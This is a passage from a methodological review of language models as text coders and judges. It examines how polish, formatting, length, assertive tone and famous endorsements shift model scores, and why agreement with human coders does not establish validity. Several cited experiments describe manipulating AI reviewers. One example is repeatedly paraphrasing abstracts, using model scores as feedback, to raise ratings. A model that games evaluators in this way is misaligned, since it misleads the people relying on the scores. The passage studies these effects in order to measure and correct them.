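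An ordinary validation might not reveal this. If polish and quality overlap as much as these percentages allow, the model wrongly approves 30 of every 100 pitches from the programme and wrongly rejects 10 of every 100 from other founders. If the two groups are equally large, it still judges 80% of all pitches correctly, with a kappa of 0.6. The researcher would have to calculate error rates separately for each group to see the problem.

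### One pair of business models, three questions

Camuffo and colleagues support their claim about surface proxies with an experiment on question wording. They gave a language model one pair of business models and asked it, from an investor's viewpoint, which was "more likely to succeed", which was "a better idea" or which was "better written". They asked each question 20 times and compared how strongly the language model favoured one business model over the other.

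The answers about success and about idea quality differed by only 0.3 percentage points, well within chance variation. Both differed from the answers about writing by 12 to 13 points, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Camuffo and colleagues call this shift a "construct-failure signature" and take it as evidence of substitution.

The experiment doesn't show that the model judged the ideas by their prose. "Which is better written?" is about a different construct, so a careful human judge could also answer it differently. The shift shows that the model is sensitive to what it is asked. If anything, the result is slight evidence against substitution. A model that judged the ideas purely by their prose should have answered all three questions the same way, but the answers about ideas stayed close to those about success and differed from those about writing.

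It does not rule out substitution either. The model might have given the writing some weight when it judged the ideas, or relied on another surface feature, such as promotional language, for both success and idea quality. The answers to those two questions might agree closely because the model does not distinguish a good idea from a likely success, or because one of the two business models is better on both counts. Repeating the questions 20 times reduces the noise in the answers about this pair, but does not show how the model would judge other pairs.

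To show substitution, the experiment would have to keep the question fixed and change the texts. A researcher could take many pairs of business models, write a polished and a plain version of each, and have readers confirm that the two versions have the same content. The researcher would then ask the language model which idea in each pair is better, showing it one polished and one plain version, and repeat the question with the styles swapped. If the model tended to choose the polished version, its scores would have construct-irrelevant variance. To test for under-representation, the researcher would use pairs in which experts agree that one idea is clearly better, and write both in the same style. If the model barely preferred the better idea, its scores would under-represent the construct.

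Camuffo and colleagues also claim that vagueness causes the problem. Testing this would require running the whole experiment twice, once with a vague question and once with a carefully defined one, to see whether polish has more influence under the vague one.

### Can agreement show that a measure is valid?

In practice, researchers rarely run such experiments and mostly rely on agreement with human coders. Pita argues that this can never be enough, however high the agreement. His argument runs roughly as follows:

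1. A theory defines the construct and states what must be true of a text for the label to apply. His main example comes from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into types such as care, fairness and authority. A text expresses care if it presents a sentient being as suffering, treats the suffering as morally relevant and takes a stance on it. The coder also has to distinguish care from the neighbouring types.
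2. A label is a valid measurement only if the process that produced it tests for those things. Messick called this the "substantive aspect" of validity.
3. Surface features often accompany the construct, so a coder can arrive at the right label without testing for any of them. Words such as "harm" and "suffering" are common in texts that express care, but they also appear in a clinical report of an injury.
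4. An agreement score compares one set of labels with another. It contains no information about how either coder arrived at them.
5. Agreement therefore shows that the model is a reliable coder, but not that it measures the construct.

For the third step, Pita cites a 2019 experiment by McCoy and colleagues, who trained several models, including an early language model called BERT, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Sentences that share most of their words usually do follow from one another, so they wrote test cases in which this rule of thumb gives the wrong answer. The models scored below 10%, while random guessing would have scored 50% and human annotators scored 97%. A score this far below chance shows that the models were systematically following the overlap in words, since a model that was merely bad at the task would have scored close to 50%. The models were small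 by current standards, and the task is simpler than coding a theoretical construct, so the experiment establishes that such shortcuts exist but not how common they are today.

Pita also thinks that blaming models' failures on a lack of access to meaning would miss the point, because a model could understand every sentence of a text and still choose its label from an overall impression, without checking the conditions the theory sets. For the same reason, he doesn't accept better prompts or fuller definitions as solutions in themselves. Either might lead the model to apply the construct properly, but the agreement score would look the same if the model had only moved to a closer correlate of the construct.

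The third and fourth steps are enough to show that agreement alone can't establish validity, as does the example of the polished pitches. The second step is more debatable, because researchers can't observe how a human coder arrives at a label either, and they have usually accepted human labels without that evidence.

Agreement is also more informative when it covers many kinds of text. *GPT as a Measurement Tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026) compared labels from OpenAI's models with human labels on more than 1,000 yes-or-no classification tasks from over 300 datasets. The best models had a median accuracy of about 85%. No single proxy, such as polish, could produce this result on tasks as different as recognising sports articles and sorting legal filings. But each task could still have its own proxy; a model could recognise most sports articles by their vocabulary, for example.

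### Removing the signal

A better reply to Pita is that researchers don't need to see the process if they can change the text. Asirvatham and colleagues did this with a method they call signal stripping, in which they removed everything in a text that bears on the construct, left in the material a model could use to infer it, and checked whether the rating fell.

GPT wrote 1,000 campaign speeches for British Labour politicians, none mentioning the environment, and 1,000 paragraphs in favour of environmental protection. The speeches averaged 93.5 out of 100 for being pro-environment with one of these paragraphs added, and 2.2 without it. Their rating for being left-wing hardly changed (97.1 with the paragraph and 93.8 without). The speeches therefore still contained plenty of material from which a model could have guessed a politician's environmental views, but it made little use of that material.

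Asirvatham and colleagues repeated the test on real information about local business regulation in American counties, which a model with web access had compiled into reports. They had GPT delete the environmental content but left in the county names, so a model could still have guessed how strict the rules were from the county's politics. Ratings for restrictive environmental regulation fell by 81%, while ratings for local business taxes changed by less than 10%. GPT had missed some environmental passages, which accounted for part of the remaining 19%.

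The method also provides a correction. If the stripped text still gets a high rating, that part of the rating must come from inference, and the researcher can subtract it from the original rating. Because the deletion was incomplete, Asirvatham and colleagues add back an estimate of how much the leftover passages contributed:

corrected rating = original rating − stripped rating + δ × leftover content

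Here δ, estimated by regression, is the number of rating points each unit of leftover content adds to the stripped rating. For the county reports, the corrected ratings were very similar to the originals (R² = 0.86).

These results are evidence against under-representation, since the ratings fell sharply when the construct disappeared and the context stayed. An experiment like this can distinguish real measurement from a particular correlate without access to the model's reasoning, so Pita goes too far when he writes that no current method can tell real measurement from a correlate.

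But these tests don't settle whether a model asked to score idea quality would score a correlate instead. An environmental passage is either in a speech or not, and a researcher can delete it without changing the rest. Idea quality can't be separated from a pitch in this way. The correlate in these tests was political context, and a model that doesn't infer positions from politics might still give higher scores to good prose. The cleanest result also comes from speeches that GPT wrote, which probably state their positions more plainly than real ones do. OpenAI supported the research, and two of the three authors worked there.

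Pita instead proposes collecting evidence about the process through what he calls grain calibration, which splits each construct into smaller questions that the model answers separately.

### When people and models make the same mistake

Pita's argument would matter less in practice if human coders always identified the construct correctly, because a model that relied on a proxy would then disagree with them whenever the proxy failed. The problem is harder when the coders and the model rely on the same proxy. To detect this, researchers need an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the text.

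Speed dating offers an outcome to check ratings against, because couples who like each other exchange contact details. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Verbal Indicators of Romantic Attraction?* (2024), Matz, Peters and colleagues had ChatGPT and Claude 3 predict how well 964 speed dates had gone. The predictions correlated with various measures of success at between 0.12 and 0.23. According to Pita, people who rated the same transcripts agreed with the model more closely (0.21 to 0.35) than either agreed with the actual exchange of contact details (about 0.12). He also reports that both people and models treated negation (words such as "no" and "not") as a sign of rejection, although it weakly predicted attraction in these conversations.

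Here the coders agreed partly because they shared a wrong assumption. A researcher who validated the model against the human ratings would have counted its misreading of negation as a success.

The example is limited, though. The correlations are all low, so people and models did not agree very much. We would also expect them to agree with each other more than with the outcome even if they read the transcripts perfectly, because whether two people exchange details depends on things that no transcript records, such as their looks. The mistake about negation is therefore better evidence than the gap between the correlations, but the figures don't show how much of the agreement that mistake explains. Pita notes that this is a single study, and that it was about predicting an outcome rather than coding a construct.

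### Errors that follow the respondents

In the invented example, the proxy did the most damage when polish differed between groups of founders. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, looked for errors of this kind in real data. They had transcripts of 2,407 interviews in which Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts in Cox's Bazar talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews. Ashwin and colleagues focused on 19 of the codes, such as religious aspirations, low educational ambition and awareness of how to reach a goal.

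ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and two versions of Meta's Llama 2 coded the same material. Each prompt defined a single code, explained when to use it and gave four worked examples with reasons. The prompt for religious aspirations, for instance, listed goals that counted, such as becoming an Islamic scholar, and excluded religious activities that the child had already taken up.

For comparison, Ashwin and colleagues trained small statistical classifiers on the sociologists' codes, a method they call iQual. They tested everything on interviews that the classifiers had not seen:

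| Method | Average F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| iQual | 0.54 | 97% |
| ChatGPT | 0.41 | 91% |
| Llama 2 | 0.29 | 85% |
| Llama 2, chat version | 0.27 | 85% |

Accuracy is misleading here because most codes are rare, so a coder who never used a rare code would still be right about it nearly every time. The models instead used most codes too often. In the sociologists' coding, secular aspirations were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones, but in ChatGPT's they were about three times as common.

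Ashwin and colleagues then tested whether the errors were random. For each code, they regressed the errors on the respondent's characteristics, including refugee status, sex, education, income and the sex of the eldest child. The classifiers' errors were related to these characteristics for only one of the 19 codes, while the language models' errors were for many. Pita, citing the version published in 2025, puts the number at ten for the best language model.

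Such errors can change a study's conclusions. In the sociologists' codes, refugees expressed low educational ambitions more often than hosts did, and parents of sons and parents of daughters did not differ significantly. A researcher with only ChatGPT's codes would have missed the difference between refugees and hosts, which was not significant in those codes, and would have wrongly reported that parents had low ambitions more often for sons.

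Pita thinks these errors arose because the models took a shortcut, responding to surface features that differ between refugees and hosts, or between parents of sons and of daughters. This is plausible, but as Pita acknowledges, Ashwin and colleagues' study shows only the pattern of the errors, not their cause. Nobody varied the wording of an answer while keeping its meaning fixed. Ashwin and colleagues suspect that the models reproduced preconceptions from training data that hardly includes these populations. Translation could also have contributed, since the models worked with machine translations into English, and some of the interviews had already been translated from Rohingya into Bengali.

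Errors can be related to a group even when the model treats every group the same way. Suppose a model misses half of all real cases and makes no other mistakes. If 40% of one group and 20% of another express low ambition, the model will find 20% and 10%. Its errors are twice as large in the first group because there were more cases to miss. Error rates that are the same for everyone can shrink a real difference, but they can't produce one where none exists, except by chance. The false result about sons is therefore better evidence of something like a proxy than the missing result about refugees, though it is one result among many comparisons and might be a coincidence.

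The classifiers' success shows that the transcripts contained enough information to do better, which Pita takes to rule out task difficulty as an explanation. But the classifiers had learned from hundreds of interviews with the same population, while the language models had seen only a definition and four examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate what the language models were doing wrong. These are also old models, and current ones would probably make fewer errors, though that doesn't tell us whether the remaining errors would be random. The errors matter for the claim about vague rubrics because they occurred under detailed instructions. If a proxy was responsible, a definition and worked examples did not prevent it.

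### Why accuracy does not protect a regression

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, give the general result behind such cases. Let V be the label that the researcher would assign after reading a text carefully, and V̂ the model's label. The error is Δ = V̂ − V. Suppose the researcher wants to know how the label depends on some characteristic W, such as refugee status, and runs a regression with the model's labels in place of the correct ones. Then

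β = β* + λ

where β is the coefficient that the researcher gets, β* is the one that correct labels would give, and λ is the coefficient from a regression of the error Δ on W. The bias is therefore exactly the extent to which the errors vary with W. If they don't vary with W, λ is zero, and even a rather inaccurate model gives the right answer on average.

In the polished-pitch example, the model labels 80% of the programme's pitches good when 50% are, so its average error there is +0.30. For other founders, it labels 40% good when 50% are, so its average error is −0.10. The difference between these errors, 0.40, is the entire false gap. When the model's label is the explanatory variable rather than the outcome, the formula is more complicated, but the bias still depends on how the errors relate to the other variables.

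High accuracy limits the bias but doesn't remove it. A model with 95% accuracy could create a false difference of up to 10 percentage points between two equal-sized groups if every error added to that difference. If one group made up only 5% of the texts, every label in that group could be wrong. Ludwig and colleagues prove that skipping validation is safe in every possible study only if the model labels every text correctly.

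They also show that the choice of model and prompt can change a study's results. They had five OpenAI models label financial headlines from 2019 as good, bad or neutral news for a company, using nine prompts for each model, and then estimated how the labels related to the company's later stock returns. The size of the estimated relationship varied widely between combinations of model and prompt, and sometimes its direction did too. They found similar variation when models labelled the topics of 10,000 bills in the US Congress. This variation shows that at least some of the labels contain errors that matter, but not that any of the models used a proxy. Without correct labels to compare them with, a researcher cannot tell which estimate to believe.

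Ludwig and colleagues recommend the kind of correction Halterman and Keith used in their simulations. Researchers label a small random sample themselves, estimate λ from it, and subtract that estimate from β. (Their printed formula has a plus sign, but the surrounding text says to subtract, and the result above requires it.) If the model's labels are reasonably good, the corrected estimate can be more precise than one based on the small sample alone. The correction works even when nobody knows why the model errs. In the startup example, an expert who labelled a few hundred pitches from both groups would find that the model overrates the programme's founders by about 40 points relative to the others. Subtracting this would remove the false gap, even if the expert never noticed that polish caused it.

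As in the simulations, the correction can't remove errors that the expert shares with the model. If polished prose also impresses the expert, some or all of the false gap will remain. A researcher has to change the prose to find out whether it sways the expert or the model.

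## Fluency and promotional tone as stand-ins

Several research teams have changed the style of a text, kept its content roughly the same, and measured how much a model's score changed. Most used research papers, test answers or chatbot replies rather than business ideas. Some surface features changed the scores considerably and others hardly at all, and the results differ between models.

### Why polish accompanies quality

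Fluency covers grammar, spelling, vocabulary, formatting, length and formal style. In ordinary text, it is a fairly good sign of quality, because people who have thought hard about a subject often write about it carefully, and important documents go through more rounds of editing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, point out that stronger research papers also tend to have more polished and confident prose, so comparing existing papers can't separate research quality from writing style. Good arguments and good writing therefore often appear together in the text that language models learn from.

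Later training can strengthen the association. Developers commonly show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train the model to produce the kind of answer people choose. The training data doesn't include the reasons for these choices. If people pick the tidier answer when they lack the time or knowledge to check the content, the model learns to favour tidiness.

Human ratings can closely follow a text's origin. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested automated judges on ChatGPT's and Reddit users' answers to questions from a Reddit forum. A baseline given only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote each answer, and not the text, matched the human label 68.1% of the time. The judges, which were given the text, matched it 65% to 72% of the time, and none differed significantly from the baseline. A judge that only recognised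 ChatGPT's style would have done about as well, but nothing shows that these judges were responding to style, and ChatGPT's answers may simply have been better.

### When polish belongs to the construct

Whether polish is a proxy depends on what the researcher wants to measure. A spelling mistake is relevant when scoring writing quality but not when scoring the soundness of an idea. Length is harder to classify, because a more complete answer usually needs more words. Clarity matters up to a point for almost any construct, since nobody can credit an idea they can't understand. But once a pitch is clear, making it more elegant should not raise its score for idea quality.

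A rubric meant to measure writing can still give too much weight to form. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, analysed the scores of 30 Korean argumentative essays, six written by students and 24 by four language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature scored every essay out of 100 points, using 16 criteria. Because only humans scored the essays, the study is evidence about rubrics and human readers, not model judges.

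The models' essays averaged 71.8 points and the students' 53.4. Because the total is a sum, Park and Han could calculate how much each criterion contributed to the gap of 18.35 points:

| Criterion | Models' average minus students' |
|---|---|
| Spelling and other orthographic norms | +4.72 |
| Style suited to the genre | +3.47 |
| Complete paragraphs | +2.47 |
| Sentence construction | +2.15 |
| Sufficient evidence | +2.06 |
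| Creative expression | −0.75 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | −1.18 |
| Creative content | −3.06 |

The table lists the five criteria that favoured the models most and the three that favoured the students most. The other eight together added about 8.5 points to the models' lead. Spelling and style account for 44.7% of the gap. Without those two criteria, the models would still lead by about 10 points, partly because they gave more evidence for their claims. So the rubric rewarded more than form, but it gave half of its points to expression. The official Korean framework that the readers drew on gives expression 10 points out of 45.

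The readers agreed well on the total and poorly on the criteria where students did best. Park and Han measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, a statistic for numeric ratings on which 1 means perfect agreement. For the average of the three readers, the correlation was 0.82 for the total, 0.41 for creative content and 0.23 for natural phrasing. A researcher who kept only the criteria with high agreement would drop creativity and give form even more weight in the rubric.

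The study has only two student essays for each school level. The readers also helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from models, and they guessed each essay's origin while scoring it. Both could have affected the gap. This objection applies less to spelling, where all 72 ratings of the models' essays were at the maximum. Spelling can still separate careful students from careless ones, but it can't show which of two model-written essays is better.

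Models that grade essays may also weigh errors differently than people do. Rao and Callison-Burch cite a 2026 study by Mathew and colleagues in which language models penalised minor errors that human graders discounted. In that case the errors are relevant to the construct, but the models give them the wrong weight.

### A scoring system that mostly ignored polish

The most thorough study of irrelevant features is Walsh and Ivan (2026), *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, which examines a situational judgement test. Students read or watch a short scenario, such as two friends disagreeing over how to run a group project, and write what they would do. The test measures skills such as collaboration and problem-solving, so writing quality should not affect the score.

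In the scoring system, language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series first check an answer for specific features, such as a suggestion for resolving the conflict. A regression that Walsh and Ivan fitted to the scores of trained human raters then converts these features into a score from 1 to 5, so the language models never have to rate the answer's overall quality.

Walsh and Ivan altered 545 answers in various ways and scored them again. They reported each effect as Cohen's d, the change in the average score divided by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

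| Change to the answers | Average score | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Sentence added to name the skill being tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Restatement of the scenario added | 3.12 | +0.01 |
| Stock phrase added about being respectful and non-judgemental | 3.28 | +0.16 |
| 30% of characters altered at random | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| 40% of characters altered at random | 2.24 | −0.70 |
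| Rewritten at a third-grade reading level | 2.89 | −0.19 |
| Rewritten at a first-year university reading level | 3.22 | +0.10 |
| Answer moved to another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Answer moved to a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

Length alone did not raise scores. Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer without changing their scores, and repeating the whole answer lowered the scores. Older systems behaved differently. Walsh and Ivan cite a 2025 study by Ravindran and Choi in which repeating the whole answer raised scores by 0.93 points on a six-point scale. The system in that study used a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, but not a large language model.

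Spelling errors hardly affected scores until the text became almost unreadable. With 30% of characters altered, "These results indicate" became "These esflts indicape", and scores fell by only 0.13 points. Human raters seem less forgiving, since Walsh and Ivan cite earlier research in which spelling errors made a large difference to trained raters' scores.

Sophisticated writing had a small effect, which Walsh and Ivan describe as negligible for texts up to about six school grades apart. Over the full range they tested, though, the average score rose almost steadily with reading level, from 2.89 to 3.22. Lost content could explain some of this rise, because the simplest versions averaged 42 words and the originals 54. The stock phrase also may not be an irrelevant feature, since saying that one would be respectful is a little evidence of interpersonal skill, even if the student has memorised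 the sentence.

Moving answers to the wrong question changed scores much more than any realistic change in style did. This is evidence against the second half of surface-proxy substitution, in which the score responds too little to the construct. But answers moved to another question that tested the same skill still averaged 2.38, so students could earn some credit for general signs of collaboration that did not address the problem they were given.

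The study covers one system and one test, and both authors work for the company that administers it. It also does not compare the prompt with a vaguer one. The system may have resisted polish because the model had to find specific behaviours, because the regression gave weight only to relevant features, or because recent models are less affected by it. To find out which, Walsh and Ivan would have to give the same model the same altered answers and ask it only to rate collaboration from 1 to 5.

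### Formatting, length and vocabulary

Model judges that compare two chatbot replies seem more susceptible to presentation. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) created pairs of replies with matching content. In one set of 50 pairs, one reply was about 2.8 times as long as the other. In another set, one reply used Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, and the other was plain prose. The judges could declare a tie, which was the right answer for every pair.

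Soumik's score is the share of pairs in which a judge chose the formatted or longer reply minus the share in which it chose the plain or shorter one. A score of 1 means the judge always chose the formatted or longer reply, and 0 means it had no preference.

| Judge | Formatted over plain | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
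| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting had a large effect on four of the five judges. Two people who judged 30 of the same pairs chose the formatted reply 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it in 53% of those pairs, and the other judges chose it in 73% to 97%. The human sample is tiny, but it suggests that a real gain in readability does not explain most of the judges' preference.

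Three judges favoured longer replies, while Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards shorter ones. Its score of −0.12 is a difference of only six pairs out of 50, so it could be due to chance. In a separate test, Soumik cut replies short so that the longer version was more complete, and every judge chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. The judges that favoured padding could therefore also detect missing content, at least when the omission was obvious.

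These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current judges may behave differently. The basic prompt also didn't define what makes a reply better. If "better" includes ease of reading, a mild preference for bullet points is defensible, though probably not one as strong as Gemini's.

Other recent evidence suggests that length matters little in some settings. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) reports correlations of at most 0.15 between the length of an answer and the score a model judge gave it. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of two specially trained models, but did not score higher for it. These correlations don't rule out an effect of length, which could still have helped if the longer answers were worse in other ways.

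The strongest evidence on vocabulary and sentence structure comes from an experiment by Li and colleagues. They took 120 papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite each one, with more sophisticated words and syntax in some rewrites and simpler ones in others. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, then reviewed the papers on ICLR's ten-point scale. On average, the sophisticated versions scored 0.02 points higher than the originals and the simple versions 0.01 points higher, which is practically no difference.

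This null result is a useful check on studies that only observe existing texts. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, describe their earlier finding that linguistically complex abstracts tend to get higher scores from ChatGPT. In many fields, this association was stronger than the one between complexity and the average expert score of the author's department. But when Li and colleagues changed the language itself, scores did not change. Complex abstracts may therefore score well because of something else they have in common, such as their subject or length, rather than the complex language itself. The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, since they used different models and ChatGPT saw only titles and abstracts.

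### What counts as promotional language

Promotional language presents a thing as better, newer or more important than a neutral description would. *Hype or not?* (2025), which deals with biomedical research, defines hype as exaggerated or subjective language that authors use to glamorise or promote their work. It starts from 140 adjectives that linguists compiled from research texts, but notes that whether a word such as "meticulous" is hype depends on context.

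The linguists tested whether they could delete an adjective, or replace it with a neutral one, without changing the information in the sentence. This is usually possible with "revolutionary", but other words on a closely related list, such as "first", "largest" and "international", can state facts. If a founder writes that a product is "the first to treat this disease", deleting "first" removes a claim that would be very important if true. An experiment on promotional tone therefore has to separate the enthusiasm from the claims.

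No published experiment appears to have had a language model score the same startup pitches or grant proposals with and without promotional wording. Camuffo and colleagues have this case in mind, and it is also behind Tang and colleagues' warning about pitch decks. The nearest evidence comes from research papers.

### Promotional tone in research papers

Kousha and Thelwall looked for explicit claims of novelty in the abstracts of 99,245 journal articles that British universities had submitted to the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of research quality. They compiled 282 three-word phrases, such as "a novel approach" and "the first evidence", and found at least one in about 17.5% of the abstracts. OpenAI's models had rated each article from one to four stars, using only its title and abstract.

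Articles with a novelty phrase scored higher in all four broad groups of disciplines, by 0.08 to 0.11 stars on average. One of the models also scored originality, significance and rigour separately. The difference was mostly in originality, so the phrases were not creating a generally favourable impression that spread to every criterion. In health and life sciences, for instance, articles with such phrases scored 0.12 stars higher for originality and practically the same for rigour.

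This pattern may arise because the model gives credit for the phrase itself, or because authors mostly write "a novel approach" when their approach is novel. The assessment body had deleted the expert scores for individual articles, so Kousha and Thelwall used each department's average score instead. In 33 of 34 fields, ChatGPT ranked articles with novelty phrases higher, relative to this average, than articles without them. But a department's average is weak evidence of which of its articles are original.

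Experiments can distinguish the two explanations by changing the wording of the same paper. Besides vocabulary, Li and colleagues varied five aspects of how authors present their work, making a stronger and a weaker version for each. The table shows the average change in score from the original paper.

| What changed | Stronger version | Weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable comparisons in the results | +0.29 | −0.30 |
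| Assertiveness about claims and novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Signposting of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Formality of technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 |

Assertiveness is the closest of these to promotional tone. The assertive version of a paper scored about half a point higher than the cautious version on the ten-point scale, and was 12 percentage points more likely to score 6 or more, which counts as acceptable. Most of the gap came from the penalty for caution, so hedging properly could lower a paper's score more than overselling would raise it.

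Li and colleagues also found that assertiveness and emphasis on results affected the reviewers' scores for soundness and contribution more than their scores for presentation. The models thus treated a change in tone as a change in scientific merit. If the content stayed the same, this is a clear example of construct-irrelevant variance.

That condition is the experiment's weak point. The rewriting models could edit the whole paper, including captions, tables and the interpretation of results. Software checked that citations, equations and code were intact, but the only safeguard for the meaning of the rest was the models' instructions. Some assertive versions may therefore have claimed more than the originals did. Emphasising favourable comparisons could also help a reviewer notice evidence that was hard to see before. Hedges are also normally informative, because authors know things about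 their experiments that readers don't, so a reviewer who trusts them is not obviously mistaken, even though a model added them in this experiment.

The effects also varied between the reviewing models. Claude Sonnet 5 scored rewritten papers about 0.2 points below the originals on average, while some of the other models scored them slightly higher. All the models tended to favour the more assertive version over the more cautious one. No humans reviewed the rewritten papers, so the experiment can't show whether models are more easily swayed than human reviewers.

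A stricter prompt did not make the models less sensitive to tone. Li and colleagues repeated the reviews with a prompt that required concrete evidence for high ratings and told the models not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Average scores fell by 1.36 points, but the gap between assertive and cautious versions was 0.61 points, compared with 0.47 under the standard prompt.

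This result is relevant to the claim about vague rubrics but does not test it directly. The strict prompt included a demand for more evidence and a warning about a particular bias, but no description of what a paper at each level of merit looks like. A rubric with those descriptions might work better, and the result suggests that a warning is a poor substitute for them.

Kousha and Thelwall describe other experiments with similar results. Li, Zhang and colleagues edited the abstracts of 80 rejected or model-written papers. AI reviewers' ratings rose when the edits rephrased the abstract, stressed novelty or overclaimed. Kaneko repeatedly paraphrased the abstracts of 640 manuscripts, using models' review scores as feedback. Ratings of the full papers rose although the rest of the text stayed the same. Kaneko's result shows that authors can find wording that raises models' ratings. It does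 not show how much ordinary differences in tone matter, because few authors repeatedly revise an abstract to raise a model's score.

All of these experiments hold the content fixed and test whether scores respond to style, so they don't show whether scores respond too little to changes in scientific quality. Models that give an extra fifth of a point for confident wording may still distinguish good papers from bad ones, like the coder in the earlier example who scored the idea but added a bonus for polish. That bias is worth correcting, but it isn't a full substitution of style for quality.

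### How human evaluators respond to promotion

People may respond to promotional language too, which matters because researchers use human labels as the standard. In *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) analysed 16,730 funded and unfunded grant applications. Most went to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, and the rest to the US National Institutes of Health and National Science Foundation. The team counted how often each application used 139 promotional words such as "unique" and "groundbreaking". These words made up about one in a hundred words in a typical application.

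Grant applications with more promotional words were more likely to succeed. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the predicted chance of funding rose from 11% for applications with the fewest such words to 21% for those with the most, after controlling for the applicant's publications, citations, previous grants, age and gender, and for the field and year.

The link between promotional words and funding may not be causal. Peng and colleagues also found that applications with more promotional words drew on more unusual combinations of earlier research, a common measure of novelty. When funded, these applications led to papers in journals with higher citation rates. Promotional language therefore partly reflected the quality of the work. But the novelty measure did not predict funding, so a preference among reviewers for that kind of novelty probably does not explain the link. Reviewers may have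 responded to the words, or to some other strength that confident applicants share.

In a computer experiment, Peng and colleagues replaced promotional words in funding applications with neutral synonyms. A small language model then rated most of the applications as less positive in sentiment, which is roughly what one would expect from removing positive words. The experiment does not show that the wording affected funding decisions, because the model estimated emotional tone rather than merit and no reviewer saw the altered versions.

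In patent applications, the association is reversed. Zhao, Zhang and Peng (2026), in *Unintended Negative Impacts of Promotional Language in Patent Evaluation*, used a similar word list to study 2.7 million applications to the US patent office. After matching applications on other measured characteristics, they found that those in the fifth with the least promotional language were 5.5 percentage points more likely to receive a patent than those in the fifth with the most. The penalty appeared in all eight technical areas except electrical inventions.

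Yet the more promotional patent applications were, if anything, slightly more novel, and the resulting patents received more citations. Zhao and colleagues suggest that examiners read enthusiasm as overstatement. The two studies' results may differ because patent examiners compare specific claims with earlier inventions, whereas grant reviewers judge the promise of work not yet done. However, neither study randomly assigned the wording.

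The two studies make a model's agreement with human judges harder to interpret when the model is used to score ideas. A model that favours promotional language might agree well with grant reviewers and badly with patent examiners, even if it assesses the ideas themselves equally well. Promotional words are a weak sign of novelty in both settings, so a model that uses them would not be entirely wrong. But anyone can add such words, and once founders know that a model favours "groundbreaking", the word no longer indicates novelty.

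Some evidence suggests that models can also give too little weight to the novelty that people reward. Kousha and Thelwall describe a study by Machado (2026) in which GPT-4o compared pairs of proposals from 139 submitted to the Austrian Science Fund. Proposals that human reviewers had rated as more novel were more likely to be funded, but were no more likely to win GPT-4o's comparisons. The study was small, used an old model and did not vary the wording.

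### A famous backer

A pitch can also promote an idea by naming its backers. In the endorsement test by Camuffo and colleagues, naming Peter Thiel or Elon Musk as a backer, rather than an unknown person, changed the predictions of success by about 13 percentage points. The test used two business models, an online boutique for eco-friendly children's clothes and a sustainable clothing brand for millennials.

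Unlike the word "revolutionary", an endorsement contains information, because a famous backer can bring money and publicity. Camuffo and colleagues had no estimate of how much such backing improves a startup's chances. The 13-point shift therefore cannot be called a bias, since it could be too large, too small or about right.

The design also allows other explanations. The prompt describes two business models, but the added sentence refers only to "this model", so it is unclear which one the famous person supports. The unknown backer was Saeid Kazemi, one of the paper's authors. His name differs from the other two in more than fame, and the ethnic background it suggests may have affected the language model's output. Camuffo and colleagues also reported no comparison with a prompt that named no backer, so the effect could come partly from a penalty for the unknown name rather than a bonus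 for the famous ones.

A better test would also have the model judge which idea is better. If the famous name changed those answers just as much, the model would probably be using fame as a proxy for merit. An experienced investor's approval could still be evidence that the idea is good, so the researcher could instead name a celebrity with no business experience, or state that the investor chose the startup at random. Either change would remove most of that evidence while keeping the fame.

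Research papers are a somewhat clearer case. Kousha and Thelwall cite a 2025 experiment by Howell and colleagues in which GPT-4o mini gave identical manuscripts lower scores when they appeared to come from less prestigious institutions. The model had the manuscript itself to judge, and an institution's money or publicity doesn't improve a finished paper. The institution's name could still hint at things a reader can't check, such as how carefully the authors ran their experiments.

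If the score for the startup pitches is supposed to measure idea quality, the researcher can delete a backer's name before the model reads the pitch. But if the score is supposed to predict success, deleting the name could make the prediction worse.

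## Label meanings and number habits learned in training

Training exposes a language model to words like "toxic" and "protest" in many texts, so the model attaches a meaning to each label name before it reads the researcher's definition. It uses this learned meaning, the label prior, to decide cases the codebook leaves open. The label prior may also conflict with rules the codebook does contain, and a more careful definition might not be enough to override it.

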